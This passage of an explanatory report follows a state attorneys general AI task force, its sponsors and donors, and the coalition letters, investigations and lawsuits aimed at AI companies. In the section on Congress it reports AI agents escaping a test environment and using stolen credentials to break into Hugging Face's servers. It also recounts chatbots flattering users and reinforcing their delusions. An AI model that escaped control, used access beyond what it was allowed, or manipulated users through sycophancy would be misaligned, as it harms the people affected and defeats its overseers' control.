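Larger sponsors got more access. The Associated Press' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip* describes a 2023 brochure that offered companies three seats at events during the year for $20,000, or 30 seats for $150,000. The brochure listed more than 200 companies as sponsors. CNN found that donors who gave $100,000 also got speaking slots and invitations to exclusive events that $30,000 donors did not get.

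The AGA's trips attracted the most attention. In 2023, about a dozen attorneys general traveled free to South Africa for an AGA visit that included a safari, wine tours and a five-star hotel. Lobbyists and lawyers for Uber, Amazon and Pfizer were also on the guest list. The next year, the AGA offered each attorney general a $15,000 flight allowance for a trip to Normandy. A Utah state auditor found that Brown's predecessor, Sean Reyes, had not been "reasonably transparent" about his travel, including AGA trips to England, Ghana and Spain. Reyes replied that the audit had found no misuse of public money.

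CNN also reported that sponsors could suggest speakers, white papers and working groups, depending on how much they gave. A sponsor might well suggest a task force on which companies help write safeguards for their own industry, though there is no evidence that any sponsor did.

Christopher Toth, a former executive director of NAAG, argued that lobbyists pay for the AGA's trips and that passing the money through the AGA shields attorneys general from being accused of taking it. Richard Painter, who was an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, was more concerned with appearances, and told CNN that "public trust is destroyed by this kind of thing." Brian Frosh, a former attorney general of Maryland, found the events useless. At the AGA dinners he went to, he sat beside one lobbyist and then moved to another table to sit beside another.

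Tania Maestas, the AGA's deputy director, said the group plays no part in lawsuits by attorneys general and does not act on companies' instructions. Being in the same room as someone is "not influence," she told CNN, and "AGs are better than that." She added that many speakers come from organizations that give the AGA nothing. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who was on the list for the South Africa trip, said the trips involve real work for his constituents. NAAG has also come to support the trips since Toth left. It co-sponsored the one to Normandy, and its current director, Brian Kane, argues that formal meetings go better when people already know each other.

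Both sides can cite Amazon's history with the AGA. In 2021 Amazon was in the group's top tier, which required $500,000. Paying evidently did not protect it from being sued, because in September 2023, 17 states joined the Federal Trade Commission in suing it for abusing monopoly power. Two months later, a senior member of Amazon's policy team was on the attendance list for South Africa, and several of the attorneys general suing the company appear to have accepted invitations too. The records do not show whether anyone discussed the case.

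Colin Provost, a political scientist at University College London who studies attorneys general, told the Associated Press that such events often look bad but that a corrupting influence is harder to prove. That seems right, because the most worrying influence would be to keep an attorney general from opening an investigation or proposing a safeguard, and neither would appear in travel records. The practical remedy for the task force would be to publish its membership, funding and drafts so that outsiders could judge the safeguards.

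### Gifts to the parties' associations

AI companies also give money to the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) and the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA). These are partisan campaign committees, and neither is part of the AGA. Moore, writing for the investigative newsroom Sludge in July 2026, found that technology companies developing AI had given the two more than $2 million since the start of 2025. His figures for the main AI developers add up as follows:

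| Company | To DAGA | To RAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $300,000 | at least $250,000 |
| Amazon | $280,000 | at least $125,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Microsoft | $52,500 | none reported |
| xAI | $25,000 | none reported |
| Anthropic | none reported | $250,000 |

More than half of the $2 million arrived within a few months in 2026, as states were passing AI laws and suing AI companies. xAI gave DAGA its $25,000 while suing California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a law on training data. At the time, Bonta was also investigating sexual deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Neither association answered Moore's questions.

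OpenAI made its first gift to DAGA, $75,000, in April 2025, and gave RAGA the same amount in May. That October, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also a Democrat, approved the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business, after Bonta pressed it for changes. The task force followed in November, and OpenAI gave DAGA another $125,000 in March 2026. The company clearly had reasons to want good relations with attorneys general in 2025, and joining the task force would have served the same purpose as the gifts. But Moore reports no gift to Jackson or Brown personally and does not mention the task force, so his figures are better evidence of the industry's interest in attorneys general than of how these two behaved.

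Jackson has taken at least one position that AI companies probably did not welcome. He urged North Carolina's utility regulators to create separate electricity rates for data centers and other very large users, so that households would not pay for the power AI uses.

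## What the attorneys general did after the launch

The task force had apparently published no safeguards for AI developers by early December 2026, more than a year after its launch. Writing them was the easiest of its three aims for outsiders to check. Jackson and Brown did more in coalitions with other attorneys general, which wrote to Congress and to AI companies. A growing number of states also investigated or sued OpenAI, one of the task force's two founding partners.

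### One known meeting

The task force first met on January 14, 2026, two months after the launch. The law firm Orrick (2026) gives the fullest public account. Jackson called AI "the issue of our time" and spoke of medical advances as well as deepfakes and robocalls. Brown said that attorneys general can often act faster than legislatures and may sometimes have to sue. Tania Maestas of the AGA then led a discussion in which the participating states raised child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy and security, and talked about what AI could do for workers and businesses.

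Afterwards the two chairs took questions from reporters. They said their priorities were deepfake pornography, the effect of chatbots on children and holding large technology companies accountable for harmful content. They were also worried about deepfakes of political candidates.

This was a sensible agenda, but Orrick reports only a plan to keep meeting, with no agreement on a safeguard or a date for one. The firm does not name the participating states or any company besides OpenAI and Microsoft. Others may have joined, as Jackson and Brown expected at the launch, but nobody seems to have announced it.

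The later record contains even less about the task force's work. In May 2026, the Attorney General Alliance (AGA) page for the task force listed no meetings, members or safeguards. The AGA's annual meeting that year covered AI, child safety and partnerships between government and industry, but the summary of Kelley Drye's *2026 AGA Annual Meeting Wrap-Up* mentions no safeguards from the task force. The project had not formally ended. In late September, Eastwood's *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (2026), from a radio station in Hickory, North Carolina, still described Jackson as the task force's co-leader.

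A forum can do useful work in private, and attorneys general have good reason to keep quiet about an investigation they are planning. Developers, however, cannot follow safeguards without knowing what they are. The task force may have given its partners a private draft, but more likely its work on safeguards had not gotten far.

The main joint actions and lawsuits of the following year were these:

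| Action | Attorneys general | Jackson | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress against a ban on state AI laws, November 2025 | 36 | Co-led | Co-led |
| Letter to 13 AI companies about chatbots, December 2025 | 42 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Letter to xAI about sexual images, January 2026 | 35 | Co-led | Co-led |
| Investigation of OpenAI, June 2026 | 42 | Not public | Not public |
| Letter to Congress asking for AI regulation, September 2026 | 26 | Signed | Did not sign |
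| Separate suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | 8 | Did not sue | Did not sue |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | 1 | Did not sue | Did not sue |

### The fight over state AI laws

The first letter, which opposed the proposal to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, went out on November 25, twelve days after the launch. NAAG sent the letter on the coalition's behalf. With 36 signers, it had exactly the number that NAAG's rules require. (The signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, not from 35 states and the District, as some reports had it.)

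The attorneys general pointed to existing state laws on AI-made explicit images, voter deception, spam calls and rent-setting algorithms. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. A broad ban could have put many of these laws in doubt.

"Congress can't fail to create real safeguards and then block the states," Jackson said. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) gives the example of the state's measures against using AI in child pornography, revenge porn and sextortion. This is presumably a reference to House Bill 591, which Stein had helped to draft, so Jackson was partly defending his predecessor's work.

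His office mentioned the task force only in a closing paragraph about his other work on AI, and NAAG did not mention it. The letter's other two leaders, from New York and New Hampshire, had no known role in the task force. This was a typical NAAG letter, and Jackson and Brown could have led it without a task force.

On December 11, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and contest state AI rules that obstruct national AI policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to win in court. On January 9, 2026, U.S. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI rules in court, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026*. It has no connection with Jackson and Brown's group and in a sense works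 against it.

Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, reported that the order makes an exception for state laws that protect children. The exception would cover laws on much of what Jackson and Brown said they cared about most, but not, for example, a law on deepfakes of candidates. When reporters asked about preemption at the task force's January meeting, the attorneys general said it raised constitutional concerns.

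A third route to preemption was through the Federal Communications Commission, which had opened an inquiry that could lead to federal rules overriding state ones. Orrick reported that a bipartisan group of 24 attorneys general told the commission it had no authority to issue such rules.

### Thirteen companies and a deadline

In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots. The recipients included both of the task force's partners, OpenAI and Microsoft, along with Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and several makers of AI companions.

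The attorneys general complained of sycophantic and delusional outputs. They called an output sycophantic if it "single-mindedly pursues human approval," for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or fueling their anger, and delusional if it was false or likely to mislead. They linked such outputs to suicides, murders and hospitalizations. One case involved a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. Her family had just sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoia.

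The attorneys general wanted each company to adopt policies on sycophantic and delusional outputs, test its models for safety, warn users, set up a way to recall a harmful model and allow outside audits. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes and asked them to arrange meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Those two states led the effort with Massachusetts and West Virginia.

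The attorneys general also warned that a company without adequate safeguards might be violating their states' laws, including criminal laws. In many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and the attorneys general suggested that developers could be held accountable for what their chatbots write.

This is roughly the list of safeguards the task force was supposed to write. A different coalition produced it within about a month of the launch and set a deadline two days after the task force's first meeting. The coalition's members evidently saw no need to wait for the companies to agree.

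Brown signed this letter, but Jackson is missing from the full list of signers that Inside Investigator published. Jackson's partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft probably doesn't explain his absence, since Brown had the same partnership and Jackson had co-led a similar letter to both companies in August.

### The letter to xAI

In January 2026 Jackson and Brown worked together again. Elon Musk's company xAI owns both the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Over several weeks Grok had let users turn pictures of real people into sexual images and post them on X. The New York Times found that Grok had produced 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% of them, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

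On January 23, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026) sets out what they wanted the company to explain:

- how it would make sure that Grok could no longer produce nonconsensual sexual images;
- how it would remove the existing ones;
- what it would do about the users who had made them;
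- how it would let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

Jackson's office named him as the leader, but State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* lists Jackson, Brown, Connecticut's William Tong and Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday as co-leaders. They blamed both xAI's users and the company's own choices, including a "spicy mode" and the way it marketed Grok.

xAI had already introduced some measures in the week before the letter. The attorneys general acknowledged that the number of sexualized images appeared to have fallen, but they wanted to be sure that the measures worked. It is hard to tell what the letter added, because xAI does not seem to have answered them publicly and was also under other pressure. Arizona had opened an investigation, California had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter (a formal demand to stop), and the removal duties in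 the Take It Down Act were four months away.

Of all the joint actions, this letter can most plausibly be attributed to the task force. The task force's two chairs co-led the letter nine days after a meeting at which they had called deepfake pornography a priority, and Jackson's office mentioned that meeting in its announcement. The task force may well have helped, but the office did not write that it had proposed or drafted the letter, and State AG Report does not credit it.

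In the letter, Jackson and Brown publicly made demands of a company that was not known to belong to the task force, so the letter was also not an example of cooperation with industry. Jackson had done much the same in August, before the task force existed.

### Back to Congress

In the summer of 2026 the attorneys general found a new reason for concern. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, reported that an unknown attacker had broken in. Within a week OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They had escaped from a closed testing environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and done dangerous and unlawful things there.

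In late September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) summarizes their argument. They traced the incidents to reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for reaching a goal and penalize it for failing. A model trained this way may take reckless steps to finish a task. The attorneys general wrote that the industry had known about such behavior for years, and that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have committed a crime.

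They asked for five things in any federal law:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks;
- government-led investigation of incidents, with public findings;
- safety staff who can make critical decisions without pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence";
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

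In 2023, Stein and his colleagues had made much smaller requests, which would have affected offenders but hardly touched developers. The 2026 signers wanted to regulate developers, partly because the new danger did not depend on a user with bad intentions. They also wanted legislation at once, without waiting for a commission's report. Few of them would have raised superintelligence in 2023, when they also had no need to defend state AI laws against Congress.

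The new requests had the same weakness as the 2023 letter, though. As Raoul's office summarized them, the attorneys general still named no bill and left Congress to decide the hard details, such as which agency would oversee testing and what would happen to a model that failed.

They also had less than half as many signers. Condemning the sexual exploitation of children carries no political risk for an attorney general, while regulating a large industry divides the parties. The coalition called itself bipartisan, but almost all of its states had Democratic attorneys general, with Oklahoma the clear exception. Jackson signed but Brown did not, so the task force's chairs were no longer asking Congress for the same thing. Not signing was still consistent with Brown's stand against preemption, since someone can defend the states' right to regulate AI without also wanting federal regulation.

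Neither the Illinois office nor Eastwood credited the task force with this letter. Eastwood mentioned it only to say who Jackson was.

### OpenAI in court

By then the states had gone beyond sending OpenAI letters. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, as part of an investigation by 42 attorneys general. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026), OpenAI had filed to go public four days earlier.

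New York demanded records on advertising and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, handles health data and treats children and older people. It also demanded records on "model sycophancy," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). The investigation may have grown out of the December letter, in which sycophancy was a main subject. The two coalitions were also the same size, but they may not have had the same members.

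It is not public whether North Carolina or Utah took part in the OpenAI probe. OpenAI declined to name the states. Condon reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) that the Associated Press had asked a dozen attorneys general for details and had not heard back by publication. With 42 offices involved, it would be a little surprising if neither state had joined.

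Florida had already become the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

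The eight states relied on their consumer protection laws to seek changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also wanted to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models until it could show that they were aligned with human values, as Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This is an ambitious request under a consumer law, and none of the letters to companies had gone so far.

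Jackson could have brought a similar suit under North Carolina's consumer protection law. But none of the North Carolina Department of Justice's announcements from the first half of October mentions OpenAI. They cover data centers, gas prices and a wedding photography case.

Party may have played a part. All of the eight attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) pointed out. They sued three weeks after a mostly Democratic group had asked Congress to regulate AI, and only Arizona belonged to both groups. But party does not explain Brown's absence.

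California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that the company had knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, which made it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wanted a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

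There is only weak evidence that OpenAI's partnership with the task force gave it some protection from legal action by North Carolina and Utah. Most other states had not sued OpenAI either, and North Carolina or Utah may have been among the 42 investigating it. States can also join a case late. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, but the $18 billion settlement of August 2026 covered claims by nearly every state.

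OpenAI responded to the October suits by promising to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." A month later, it told the Associated Press that it would keep working with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry." Developing such standards was one of the task force's aims. If the task force had published any and OpenAI had followed them, the company would have had good reason to say so, but it didn't in either statement.
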